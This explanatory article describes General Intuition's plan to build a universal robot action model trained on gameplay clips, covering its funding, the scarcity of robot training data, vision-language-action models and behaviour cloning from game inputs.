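# General Intuition and its plan for a universal robot foundation model

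## What did General Intuition announce in July 2026?

General Intuition is a New York company that trains AI models on recordings of people playing video games. Each recording comes with a log of the buttons the player pressed, so a model can learn which action followed which scene. The company wants to use such models to control physical machines, especially robots. Pim de Witte, its Dutch chief executive, previously co-founded Medal, a service where players capture and share short clips of their games. General Intuition launched in October 2025 and had about 25 employees in June 2026. By the end of September, investors valued it at $6.2 billion.

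In July 2026 de Witte gave an interview to the technology news site TechCrunch, which ran it under the headline "This startup thinks robotics is about to have its ChatGPT moment". A short summary of the story, *Startup aims to revolutionize robotics with foundation models for AI* (2026), is dated 8 July. De Witte expects general models to change robotics as they changed language software, and he wants General Intuition to supply the general model while other companies build the robots. The interview did not include a product launch.

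The headline's comparison with ChatGPT is a little loose. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was a finished product that anyone could use. De Witte's argument follows the history of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and Silicon Canals, a technology news site that covered the interview, describes it that way. Before GPT-3, a company that wanted software to sort complaints or summarise contracts would typically train a separate model for each job. Afterwards it could adapt one large general model. De Witte thinks robotics is still at the earlier stage, with each company gathering its own data for one kind of robot in one kind of place. The Next Web's *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (2026) notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already used the slogan in January, when he declared that a ChatGPT moment for physical AI was "nearly here".

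Neither Silicon Canals nor Scott's *Robots Got a Base Model and a Ticker Symbol*, which covers the same news, reports a date by which the forecast should come true or a result that would count against it, so the forecast is hard to evaluate. The strategy depends on the more testable claim that a company starting from General Intuition's model will need far less data from its own robots than a company starting from scratch.

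On the day of the interview, a robotics company could not simply sign up to get access to General Intuition's model. The company had connected its first partners, in games, simulation and robotics, to a commercial API, which lets a customer's software send data to a model and receive its output. According to GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models*, a June interview with de Witte, it planned to work with only a few companies until it released the model. Researchers could see the models in person that week at ICML, a machine-learning conference in Seoul. The company also had a research demonstration called MIRA, built with the AI lab Kyutai and the game maker Epic Games, which generates a playable imitation of the car-football game Rocket League but does not control robots. For robotics, the company pointed to a demonstration in which its model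 steered a four-legged robot around an office after training on eight minutes of real-world data.

### One base model for many robots

Suppose a company wants a four-legged robot to walk across an office to a door, avoiding a chair and anyone who steps out from behind a desk. One common way to prepare the robot is to have a person steer it repeatedly through this room and others like it while a computer records the camera images and steering commands. Engineers then train a model on those recordings. If the company later buys a robot on wheels or moves the work to a warehouse, it has to repeat much of that effort.

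De Witte proposes to do most of the training in advance, for everybody, by building a foundation model, which is a large model that its makers train once on broad data and others then adapt to many tasks. For the first stage, called pre-training, General Intuition uses gameplay in which players have crossed an enormous number of virtual rooms, streets and battlefields. In the much smaller second stage, called fine-tuning, a robot's owner would continue the training on a little data from the actual robot, so that the model adjusts to its camera, its walking speed and the delay between a command and a step. Silicon Canals reports that the company aims to save hundreds of thousands or even millions of hours of real-world recording.

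While the robot is walking, a part of the system called the policy turns each new camera image into the next movement, such as going forward, slowing down or turning left. As the robot moves, the view changes and the policy chooses again. General Intuition's main product is an action model, which predicts which action to take from what the camera shows. When such a model drives the robot, it serves as the policy. The company and its investors use the term "large action model", by analogy with "large language model".

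A world model, unlike an action model, predicts how a scene will change given the actions taken in it. For the robot in the office, a world model would take the current image and the command "turn left" and produce the view after the turn, with the chair now at the right edge. If o stands for an observation and a for an action, an action model estimates P(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), the probability of the next action given everything observed so far. A world model estimates P(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ), the probability of the next observation given the observations and actions so far.

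In an interview with GamesBeat, De Witte says the company builds models that predict the actions people take inside video games. GamesBeat describes action models as generating "optimal actions", which is an overstatement, because a model can accurately predict a player's next move and still steer badly where players do, or where a move that is harmless in a game would damage a real chair.

The body that a model controls is its embodiment, such as a game character, the four-legged robot, or a drone. General Intuition wants a single model to serve all of them, and it uses the controller to make them comparable. At the company's launch, de Witte told the newsletter Sources that the goal was to control any device whose controls can be mapped to a keyboard and mouse or to something like a gamepad (*A new bet on what comes after LLMs*). "Universal" may therefore not cover every robot equally well.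 The office example fits the scheme well because a person can steer a walking robot across a room with two thumbsticks. It is much less obvious how to map a gamepad to a robot hand that has to button a shirt, because many joints move at once.

A model performs zero-shot when it handles a setting or task for which it had no training examples. Judging a zero-shot demonstration therefore requires knowing what was new to the model. If engineers fine-tune a model on recordings from the robot in one building and the robot then crosses a room in another, the performance is zero-shot with respect to the room but not the robot. A company can truthfully describe the same walk as "zero-shot" or as "after fine-tuning", depending on whether it means the room or the robot.

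### What the company sells

Scott quotes de Witte as saying, "The generalization of the model itself is the product." By generalization he means the ability to act sensibly in places and robot bodies that were not in the training data. A robot maker can already collect the data a machine needs to cross one known office. It would pay General Intuition to avoid collecting data again for each new office or machine.

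The podcast notes to Latent Space's *World Models & General Intuition* sum up the service as "frames in, actions out", meaning that the customer's program sends video frames and the model returns actions. According to the notes, the first customers are replacing behaviour trees in games, game engines and robots that people can drive with a controller. Behaviour trees are hand-written rules for what a character or machine should do in each situation. i-SCOOP's *General Intuition bets billions that video games can teach AI to act* mentions sending four-legged robots into hazardous environments as one use.

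According to Sacra's *General Intuition*, a profile on an investment-research site, a robot developer would take roughly these steps: supply data about the environment or a specification of the task, use the API to train or fine-tune an action model inside General Intuition's learned simulation, then put the finished model on the physical robot. Sacra treats the world model as a training environment for the company's own use and the action models as its product.

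The company says it will not make robots, a choice that is as much commercial as technical, since selling its own machines would put it in competition with its customers. Silicon Canals compares this approach to that of OpenAI, which earns money from the many products other firms build on its models. It adds that even if the technology works, robot makers must be willing to depend on another company's base model. Many of them have spent years collecting data that their rivals lack. If General Intuition is right, that data will lose much of its value, so the firms best placed to test the model may also have the least reason to welcome it.

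### From Medal to General Intuition

De Witte came to robotics through games. As a teenager he built what Newcomer's *This AI Was Trained on a Billion Video Game Clips* (2026) calls the world's largest private server for the online game RuneScape, and he later founded Medal. Around mid-2024 he asked several prominent AI labs whether they would like to use Medal's clips to train their agents. Within weeks he had several offers to buy the company. He told Sources that he was quite interested at first, which he attributed to "us not understanding what we were sitting on".

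De Witte has declined to name the bidders. The press has repeatedly reported a $500 million offer from OpenAI, a figure that rests on unnamed sources. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing The Information, says OpenAI offered to buy all of Medal because it wanted the video data. Whatever the exact price, the labs' approach persuaded de Witte to train models himself instead of supplying data to others.

General Intuition launched on 16 October 2025 with $133.7 million in seed funding. Khosla Ventures and General Catalyst led the round, according to GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $133.7M in record deal*. Vinod Khosla, whose firm was an early backer of OpenAI, told Sources that it was "a pretty big bet" and that nobody yet knew which data would prove most valuable. Robots were only part of the plan at that stage. GamesBeat described a research lab dedicated to the gaming industry, and de Witte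 expected search-and-rescue drones to be the first to use the model, possibly followed by humanoid robots and self-driving cars. By June 2026 he was saying that the transfer to real robots had gone much faster than the company expected.

Reports conflict on when the next round closed. On 18 June 2026, Riley (2026), in *Game-clip AI startup General Intuition in talks to raise $300M at $2B*, and Dina (2026), in *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data*, described the fundraising as still under way. A week later Pascoe (2026), in *Dutch AI firm General Intuition raises $320 million in new round*, reported that the company had completed the $320 million round in January, at a valuation of $2.3 billion, and was only now making it public. By that account, investors agreed the price about six months before the July interview, although some coverage of the interview presents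 the money and the forecast as one piece of news. GamesBeat and i-SCOOP report that Khosla Ventures led again, while The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026) names General Catalyst. Jeff Bezos and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also took part. i-SCOOP reports that most of the money goes to computing power for pre-training the next version of the model, through a deal with the cloud company CoreWeave.

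By late August, IO+'s *AI company general intuition is on track to reach $6 billion* (2026) had reported another investment. Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026) reports that de Witte announced the round on 29 September, with Valor Equity Partners leading. The three rounds total about $674 million, and the valuation rose to 2.7 times the January figure in roughly eight months. That increase reflects investors' expectations and is not evidence that the model works on robots.

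Accounts differ on how the company relates to Medal. Sources wrote at the launch that Medal was "spinning out" a new lab, and SiliconANGLE also called it a spin-off. But GamesBeat reported in June 2026 that General Intuition did not spin out of Medal and that the two operate under a shared parent company. Mobilegamer.biz described the same structure in September, and GamesBeat's launch report had already placed the lab within the company that produced Medal. The sister-company account is more specific, and it fits how the two still operate, since Medal runs its clip service with its own 65 employees while General Intuition trains on the clips. "Spun out" is fair only in the loose sense that the founder, the data and the idea came from Medal. The Robot Report gives a founding date of 2015, a decade before the lab opened, which probably belongs to the older business.

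### Who can use the model

In June the company hoped to open its API more widely during the summer, and i-SCOOP gave the end of summer as the target. At the end of September, the company opened a waitlist instead. Mobilegamer.biz describes it as a list for partners seeking early access to the models, and Takahashi (2026) writes in *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation for training models* that the company was starting to make models available.

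*General Intuition Closed a $220 Million Round at a $6.2 Billion Valuation* (2026), on the investment site HedgeCo.Net, also reports that General Intuition was testing a commercial version of MIRA with a limited set of customers. If so, the company may eventually sell its world models as well as use them for training, which would widen the business that Sacra describes. Access to a world model alone would not give a robot maker the action model that was the focus of the July interview. In early December 2026, the waitlist was still the latest known step towards general access.

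## Why is it hard to train one model for many robots?

A robot's policy turns a camera image into a command, often many times a second, and a lower-level controller usually works out what each motor must do to carry it out. For a robot arm, the command is usually a target position for the hand. For a robot that drives or walks, it is more often a speed or a point to head for, according to Kadam and Parsa's (2026) survey of 89 works, *Vision-Language-Action Models*.

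Suppose engineers train a policy on one arm at one table, under one camera. The recordings show that when a cup appeared at a certain place in the picture, the hand moved a certain way, but they don't include the camera's position or the arm's length. If the camera shifts slightly, the same cup appears elsewhere in the picture and the policy may reach for the wrong spot. New lighting also changes the picture, even when nothing has moved. A different arm causes a different problem, because a robot with six joints can't use a command meant for seven.

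Models can fail even when a familiar scene changes only slightly. Many researchers test their models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Kadam and Parsa report that two widely used models, OpenVLA and π0, score above 90% on it but 0% in a variant that moves the objects slightly from their training positions. A newer model, π0.5, does better but scores only 38% on one group of tasks. In another variant, success drops from roughly 95% to less than 30% when the testers move the camera or start the arm in a different position. The written instruction also makes little difference to what many of the models do. They seem to have memorised the scenes more than learned the tasks.

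### How a vision-language-action model works

Many attempts at a general policy use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers make one by further training a vision-language model on robot recordings. The vision-language model has already learned from web images and text what a mug or a sink looks like.

One example is π0, which the American company Physical Intelligence released in October 2024. The company trained the 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 hours of its own recordings from seven robot set-ups, along with public data. When someone types "put the mug in the sink", the model encodes the camera images and the sentence as numbers, and also receives the current positions of the robot's joints. Kadam and Parsa write this observation as oₜ = [Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ], for images, language and the state of the body.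 A smaller part of the network, the action expert, then produces the movements by predicting a chunk of H actions at once, Aₜ = [aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊H₋₁]. The policy is therefore π(Aₜ | oₜ), the probability of a chunk given the observation.

A slow model can control a fast robot by predicting actions in chunks instead of one at a time. π0 controls robots at up to 50 actions a second, or one every 20 milliseconds, but it needs 73 milliseconds to compute an answer on a desktop graphics card. If it predicted one action at a time, it could supply fewer than 14 a second. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast interview, Physical Intelligence's Tobi Springenberg says the company's models plan about 50 steps ahead, which covers a second or two. The model in *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) also predicts 50 actions, but at ten a second, so they cover five seconds. Towards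 the end of a chunk, the robot is acting on old camera images. Simple systems also pause between chunks while the model computes the next one, but newer systems compute it while the robot is still moving.

Another difficulty for the action expert is that there is often more than one good way to move. A hand can pass a vase on the left or on the right, but the average of the two paths hits the vase. π0 and many later models avoid such averages with flow matching. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), which describes a model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, explains how this works. During training, the software mixes a recorded chunk a with random noise ε to get τa + (1 − τ)ε, where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to almost 1 (almost the recorded movement). The network learns which direction leads from the mixture towards the recording. In use, it starts from pure noise and takes five steps in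 the directions it predicts, ending at one definite movement.

Each robot action is a list of numbers, and the length of the list depends on the robot's body. A single arm might need seven numbers, while a two-armed robot on wheels needs many more. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes one design that fills shorter lists with zeros to match the longest. Xiaomi uses one long list for all robots and ignores the entries a given robot lacks when scoring the model in training. It also describes each hand movement relative to the hand's current position, so that "forward" has similar values on any arm. These formats let engineers combine recordings from many robots, but someone still has to make the recordings.

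### Why robot data is scarce

The companies that built language models found most of their training text on the internet, but people had no similar reason to upload robot movements. A video of a hand stirring a pot doesn't contain the commands that would make a robot arm do the same. Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence told Sequoia Capital that his company therefore has to create its own datasets.

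Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has tried to measure the shortage of robot data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he writes that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images behind a large vision-language model. As of August 2025, the largest reported dataset from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records its movements, held about one year of data. Later datasets are larger. Kadam and Parsa list about 20,000 teleoperated hours, or a little over two years, for LingBot-VLA, a model from January 2026. In July 2026, Xiaomi reported more than 100,000 hours, or over 11 years, which people recorded with hand-held grippers instead of robots. Eleven years is about one part in 9,000 of Goldberg's total. The comparison is rough because an hour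 of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of folding towels, and nobody knows how many hours a general robot would need.

There is good evidence that more data helps. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* compares versions of one model on four household tasks, with rooms and objects that were new to it. The model succeeded in 26% of attempts without pre-training on movements, 53% with about 2,500 hours of it, and 75% with 20,000 hours. Doubling the size of the model with 20,000 hours added only four percentage points.

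The variety of training data matters as well as the quantity. RT-1, an early Google robot model, depended more on the diversity of its data than on the amount. Hausman says that when Physical Intelligence kept collecting demonstrations of three tasks in the same way, performance stopped improving.

Teleoperation is the standard way to get more robot data, but it is slow. The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) quotes Goldberg's complaint that eight hours of teleoperation yields just eight hours of data.

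Reaching a target of 100,000 hours would take 12,500 operator-days (100,000 ÷ 8) if each operator controlled one robot and filled an entire eight-hour shift with usable recordings. A hundred operators with a hundred robots would finish in 125 working days, or 25 weeks. But operators take breaks, fail at tasks and have to put the objects back after each attempt. If only half of each shift is usable, the same team would need 250 working days, or about a year. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, that year of labour would cost $5 million, and the company would still have to buy and repair the robots.

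A well-funded company could afford that, but Goldberg's 100,000 years comes to 876 million hours. The same hundred people, working 250 days a year with no wasted time, would need nearly 4,400 years to record it. They would also have to keep moving the robots to new places, or most of the data would show the same few rooms. This is why developers look for recordings that don't need a robot and an operator for every hour.

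### Four sources of training data

Besides teleoperation, developers use simulation, video of people, and devices that a person holds or wears. The sizes below are for single models and come from Kadam and Parsa, except for the hand-held recordings.

| Source | Cost | Size | Are actions recorded? | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High: an operator and a robot for every hour | About 10,000 hours for π0 and 20,000 for LingBot-VLA | Yes, from the robot itself | Real robot and real objects |
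| Simulation | Low per hour, once the simulator exists | 7.2 million simulated runs for Qwen-VLA (not given in hours) | Yes, exactly | Good for walking and flying, weak for handling objects |
| Video of people | Low for web video, higher for new recordings | 20,000 hours of first-person video for GR00T N1.7 | No, software has to estimate them | Real objects, but human hands |
| Hand-held or wearable devices | Medium: a person but no robot | 10,000 hours in *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA*, over 100,000 in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Yes, for the device | Real objects, but no robot arm |

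Teleoperation gives the cleanest data because the recordings come from the same kind of machine that will later do the work. Most large collections belong to companies, and public ones are much smaller. *UniWAM* (2026) lists about 365 hours for DROID, a well-known single-arm dataset, and about 891 hours for AgiBot World 2026.

In a simulation, a computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once and record every movement exactly. But a policy trained this way can perform worse on a real robot, because the simulation differs from the real world. Roboticists call this difference the reality gap, or the sim-to-real gap. Goldberg notes that simulated training works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Grasping depends on tiny changes in contact, friction and the way materials bend, which are hard to measure and model. An error of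 less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Hausman attributes the difference to the fact that a walking robot mainly needs a good model of its own body, which engineers can build once, while a robot that handles objects needs a model of everything it might touch. Springenberg gives the example of a robot that folds cardboard boxes for chocolates. It worked well until a new shipment arrived with badly cut perforations, which made the flat sheets stick together, and the robot picked up two at a time. The problem would not have come up in a tidy simulation that supplied one sheet at a time. Engineers can narrow the gap between simulation and reality by randomly varying the simulated lighting, clutter and table height, but only for differences they have thought of. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of the problem, still predicts that simulation will be a cost-effective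 way to develop robots.

Video of people, by contrast, shows the real world, and there is a great deal of it. YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video, by Goldberg's count. But the video doesn't come with data on the movements, so software has to estimate how the hands moved in three dimensions, and it often loses track of them. *Learning from Incomplete Actions* (2026) measures these gaps in tracking across 1,249 first-person recordings of tasks such as folding towels and picking up rubbish. Most gaps lasted half a second or less. About a tenth lasted more than a second, but these made up 44% of the missing time. The researchers left out all their recordings of plate-wiping because the hand tracking failed their checks. Even perfect tracking would not show how hard the hand pressed. *Hand-Object Interaction in the Age of Large Foundation Models* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points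 out that seeing a hand close to an object is not enough to determine contact or force.

Some developers try to train models on video that has no recorded actions. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that compresses the change between two successive moments of a video into a short code. A second network must reconstruct the later moment from that code. The code is too short to hold the whole picture, so it tends to keep what moved. This lets the model learn from unlabelled web video, and the researchers report that it adapts to new tasks with 10 to 15 demonstrations. It still needs some robot data to learn how the codes relate to motor commands.

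Hand-held devices avoid the guesswork. A person does ordinary jobs in homes, shops or offices using a gripper like the one on the end of a robot arm, while cameras and the device record what it does. Xiaomi collected its 100,000 hours this way, without needing a robot in any of those places. But the recordings leave out the arm, and a person can twist a wrist or step around a table in ways that a particular robot can't. The recordings therefore reduced Xiaomi's need for robot data but didn't remove it. After the first stage of training, Xiaomi trained the model further on about 10,000 hours of other data, including more than 7,200 hours from its own robots.

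General Intuition relies on a fifth source, gameplay, which records the person's actions along with the pictures, as hand-held recording does, but shows a world that isn't real, as simulation does.

### Would more data be enough?

Some leading roboticists doubt that data is the main thing robots lack. At a large robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025, six roboticists debated whether data will solve their field. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) records the debate, in which the objections concerned touch, hardware and the value of older engineering methods.

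Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades and whose current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, argues that robot training data lacks information about touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he describes a Swedish laboratory experiment in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After the researchers numb her fingertips, she can still see and move her hand normally, but she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. Each human fingertip has about 1,000 touch receptors. Cameras record nothing of what these receptors sense, and teleoperation records very little, so collecting more of the same data would not supply this information. Brooks adds that speech recognition could learn from recordings because engineers already knew how to capture and replay sound, but they have no comparable technology for touch. He also thinks the hardware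 is inadequate, because nobody has built jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work.

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he doesn't think the public or investors will wait that long. He would combine learned models with classical methods, such as motion planning, that engineers can test and repair one part at a time. These robots could start paid work now and collect data as they go. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years' worth of data this way in four years of sorting parcels. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT worries more about safety. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* quotes her as saying that without mathematical models, "we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't".

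Hausman, whose company sells the data-driven approach, replies that hardware has not been the obstacle for a long time. More than ten years ago, robots could clean an entire house if a person controlled them remotely, but they could not do it alone. He concludes that they needed intelligence rather than better hands. His colleague Springenberg describes a problem with force that a little data fixed. Their coffee-making robot pressed the grounds so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table. It pressed more gently after people corrected it during 30 to 50 attempts.

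The reply works well for jobs such as tidying and folding, which a person can do through a camera with a simple gripper. It is much weaker for lighting a match, because a remote operator can't feel the match either, and a robot that copies the operator is unlikely to do better. Russ Tedrake of MIT, who argued for data in the debate, accepts part of the objection. He says robots also need sensors for force and touch, and that the field will probably need both data and models.

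Brooks's objection applies to General Intuition's data too, because a game controller doesn't record what a hand feels. The objection matters less for steering a four-legged robot across an office, where the robot mostly has to avoid touching things, than it would for picking things up.

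## How can recordings of video games teach a model to act?

A model trained on recordings that pair each scene with the player's response can learn what people do when they see a doorway, a ledge or an oncoming car.

### From a clip to a training example

Suppose a player is running down a corridor in a first-person game, where the screen shows what the character would see. A doorway appears on the left, and the player keeps holding the "forward" key while moving the mouse left. The frame at that moment, perhaps with a few earlier frames, and the action label "forward, turn left" form one training example. In the next frame the doorway is closer to the middle of the screen, and that frame and its label form the next example. Sampling a 30-second clip 20 times a second gives 600 examples.

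Each label has to match its frame in time. If the labels are off by varying amounts, some examples will pair "jump" with a frame in which the character is already falling, and the model will learn to jump too late.

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the recorded actions. Engineers adjust the model to make the following sum as large as possible:

J(θ) = Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ ; θ)

Here oₜ is the frame at step t, k is the number of earlier frames the model also receives, and aₜ is the action the player took. The policy, π, gives every available action a probability based on those frames. θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. Σₜ adds up the results for every step of every clip. The logarithm is 0 when the model gave the player's action a probability of 1, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches 0, so the model scores worst when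 it gives the player's action a probability near 0.

In a simple version with three possible actions, the model might assign probabilities of 0.5 to "forward", 0.3 to "left" and 0.2 to "right" in the corridor. The player went left, so this example adds log 0.3, or about −1.20, to the sum. Training then raises the model's internal score for "left" and lowers the other two, each in proportion to how far its probability was from its target, which is 1 for "left" and 0 for the others. One fairly large adjustment changes the probabilities to about 0.28, 0.56 and 0.15, and the example then adds −0.57.

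Other players will do other things in the same corridor. If 60 out of 100 go left, 30 go forward and 10 go right, the sum is largest, at about −90, when the model's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model that put 0.98 on "left" and 0.01 on each of the others would get about −185. Behaviour cloning therefore teaches the model how often people take each action in a given scene. The formula doesn't include whether the player won, so a common mistake counts as much as a good move.

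### Why record the actions?

A model can't always infer a player's actions from video alone, because the same change on the screen can have several causes. If the view swings to the right, the player may have turned, the character may be standing on a moving platform, or another car may have hit the player's car. Some actions also don't change the picture at all. Without a record of the player's inputs, a model can't distinguish a player who is holding "forward" against a locked door from one who has put down the controller.

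De Witte thinks his competitors' main weakness is that they infer actions from video. According to i-SCOOP, he considers this insufficient and believes action data helps a model distinguish itself from its environment and understand cause and effect. He also told GamesBeat that moving a mouse simulates eye movement, which even a camera on someone's forehead would not capture. The comparison works best for first-person games, where the mouse usually controls where the character looks.

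The usual way to fill in missing action labels is an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action taken between two frames. It estimates P(aₜ | oₜ, oₜ₊₁), which is much easier than a policy's task of choosing aₜ without seeing oₜ₊₁. Predicting whether a player will turn left requires some idea of what the player wants, but after the turn, the direction is usually visible in the frames.

OpenAI used this method in 2022 for Video PreTraining (VPT), its project on the building game Minecraft. Its researchers recorded people playing, along with their keyboard and mouse actions, and trained an inverse dynamics model on those recordings. They used that model to label a much larger collection of online videos, then trained a policy to copy the inferred actions. The collection came to 70,000 hours, all of it Minecraft, according to *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026). An inverse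 dynamics model trained on one game can't simply be used on another, where the same key may do something else and the same turn may look different.

In robotics, *CLAM* (2025) describes an inverse dynamics model that learns without labels. Much like the network of Zhang and colleagues, it learns its own numerical codes for the changes it detects. A second network, the action decoder, learns to turn those codes into commands a machine can carry out.

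A log made during play avoids these steps. RoboPapers' *Ep#42*, the notes to a podcast with de Witte and his co-founder Adam Jelley, describes the company's data as free of the noise and annotation error found in other sources. Naavik's *Inside General Intuition's Push to Build Embodied AI Agents*, the notes to a games-industry podcast, adds that game clips have a consistent first-person view and better picture quality than YouTube video. These notes say the data can include action labels "if you design your data set that way". The condition matters because a platform that kept only the video would have the same problem as everyone else.

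### NitroGen reads the controller on the screen

Magne and colleagues, a team led from Nvidia, found another source of labels. Some players who post videos online use software that shows a picture of their controller in a corner of the screen and lights up each button as they press it. The researchers collected 71,000 hours of these videos and trained software to detect the button presses from the picture.

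The software first looks for the controller on screen by comparing 25 frames from each video with about 300 pictures of common controllers. A second model then examines two frames at a time, marks each button as pressed or not, and places each thumbstick on an 11-by-11 grid. To train this model, the researchers generated eight million frames with controllers pasted on top, so they already knew the correct answers. They also varied the controllers' size and transparency, and the video quality.

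In a test against recordings of real controller inputs from six games, the software read the buttons correctly in 96% of frames on average. Its thumbstick readings had an R² of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average position. That is quite accurate, but the remaining errors would matter because thumbsticks are the most important controls for steering a robot.

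The researchers then discarded stretches in which the player did nothing more than half the time, because a model trained on all the recordings predicted "do nothing" too often. VPT had the same problem. This left about 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. The coverage is uneven, since 15 games account for more than 15,000 of those hours.

The resulting model, NitroGen, has 500 million parameters. It takes a single image of 256 by 256 pixels and outputs a chunk of 16 actions, each with 16 buttons and two numbers for each of the two thumbsticks. Its design comes from GR00T N1, an Nvidia robot model, with the language part removed. Like π0, it uses flow matching instead of choosing from a short list of actions, but it is still trained to copy what players did. The researchers found no benefit in showing it more than one past frame, probably because one frame of an action game usually contains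 enough information to react.

To test whether this training helps with an unfamiliar game, the researchers trained NitroGen on all the games but one, then fine-tuned it on the one left out. They compared it with an identical model trained from scratch on the same data from that game, using the same amount of computing. They did this for two games and reported the relative improvement in how often the model completed its tasks.

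| Game and tasks | Relative improvement from pre-training |
|---|---|
| Overhead game with randomly generated levels, average over different amounts of data | 10% |
| 3D action role-playing game, average over different amounts of data | 25% |
| The same 3D game with 30 hours of data: combat | 52% |
| The same 3D game with 30 hours of data: navigation | 25% |
| The same 3D game with 30 hours of data: tasks specific to the game | 5% |

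A relative improvement of 52% would raise a success rate of 40%, for example, to about 61%. The gains were larger for skills that many games share, such as fighting and navigation, and for the 3D game, whose genre was common in the training data. This supports de Witte's general idea that practice in many games can carry over to a new one. But pre-training hardly helped with things that only the new game required, which suggests a limit.

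NitroGen cannot plan far ahead or follow written instructions. The tests also paused the game while the model computed its next actions, whereas people around a robot would keep moving.

De Witte's word "insufficient" seems too strong, because labels read from a picture, with some errors, were good enough to train one model that plays many games. A direct log should still be more accurate, and would also cover the many players who don't display a controller. But no published experiment compares the same model trained on recorded and on inferred labels for the same clips, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

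### How much data does Medal have?

GamesBeat reported in October 2025 that Medal's clips came from tens of thousands of games. Some come from driving and flight simulators, and Mobilegamer.biz quotes de Witte as saying that "more people play with steering wheels than Waymo has cars on the road". He also says that on any given day, players crash more often in simulators than drivers do in the entire United States. These simulated crashes are useful because a self-driving car company can't safely collect many real ones.

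Most of the published totals come from the company or from interviews with de Witte, and they don't agree.

| Date | Source | Monthly players | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GamesBeat | 10 million | Hundreds of millions a month |
| December 2025 | Latent Space | 12 million | 3.8 billion in total |
| Probably early 2026 | Medal | Over 15 million | Over 2.5 billion a year |
| June 2026 | Dina | Not given | 2 billion a year |
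| August 2026 | Newcomer | Not given | About 1 billion a year |
| September 2026 | Mobilegamer.biz | Over 17 million | On track for 3 billion a year |

Growth explains some of the differences, but not why August's figure of one billion came between reports of 2.5 billion and three billion. The sources may be counting different things. Medal's figure is for clips that users capture, while the September figure is for clips they upload, and players may not upload every clip they capture. GamesBeat's launch report also mentions two billion video views a year, which someone could easily misreport as two billion clips. It seems safe to say that Medal receives at least a billion clips a year, and probably two or three times that.

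The number of hours is less certain. i-SCOOP mentions hundreds of millions. If the archive held 3.8 billion clips, they would have to average more than three minutes each to total even 200 million hours, which is long for a highlight. At 30 seconds a clip, the archive would hold about 32 million hours. That would still be roughly 800 times the size of NitroGen's dataset and over 300 times Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of hand-held recordings.

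In September, de Witte said that leading robotics models and world models train on less than 1% of the action data available to his company, Takahashi reports. Measured in hours, that is plausible even at the lower estimate. But an hour of a car-football game teaches a robot less about picking up a cup than an hour of picking up cups. The claim is also about data the company could use, and the company has not said how many clips it has trained on. That number must be smaller than the total because Medal lets players opt out.

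### Does Medal record button presses?

The Robot Report writes that the labels record exactly which button a player presses and when, and i-SCOOP calls them "exact inputs". But Medal's post on General Intuition defines actions as descriptions of what is happening, such as "Player moved forward", "not raw key presses".

According to Medal's *Enabling state of the art security and protections*, when a player presses a key, Medal's app checks that the input is a game action, translates it into a simple verb such as "jump" or "rudder-left", and discards the original. Medal presents this as a privacy measure, since a log of every key could reveal passwords and messages.

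Medal makes the software, so its description is more reliable than a press summary. The difference between recording actions and recording key presses may also be smaller than it seems. If "W" always moves a character forward in a game, then "moved forward" at a given moment contains almost the same information as the key press. Medal's app also offers an overlay like the ones NitroGen reads, drawn directly into the video, and Medal lists controller overlays among the data that the models use. Those clips show which buttons were pressed, even though Medal keeps no separate log of them.

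Verbs could even work better than keys for training a general model, because "jump" means the same thing whichever button causes it. Magne and colleagues list custom button settings as a source of errors, since the same button can do different things for different players.

But a verb may not record how far the player moved. A player can nudge the mouse to look slightly left or sweep it to turn around, and "looked left" would describe both. A robot that turned too far could drive into a wall when it needed only a small correction. Medal's clips come with descriptions of the player's actions, but Medal has not published the full list of verbs, how precisely it records their timing, or whether it keeps the distance that a mouse or thumbstick moved.

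### Small errors add up

Behaviour cloning trains a policy on scenes that people reached by playing competently. When the policy acts for itself, its own mistakes affect what it sees next. If it turns slightly too late at a doorway, it ends up closer to the frame than most players would. It has few examples of what to do there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong, and it may then face a corner that hardly appears in the recordings.

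If errors are independent, a policy that is right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 100 actions without an error (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 20 actions a second, that takes five seconds. Over 50 seconds, the chance falls to about one in 23,000.
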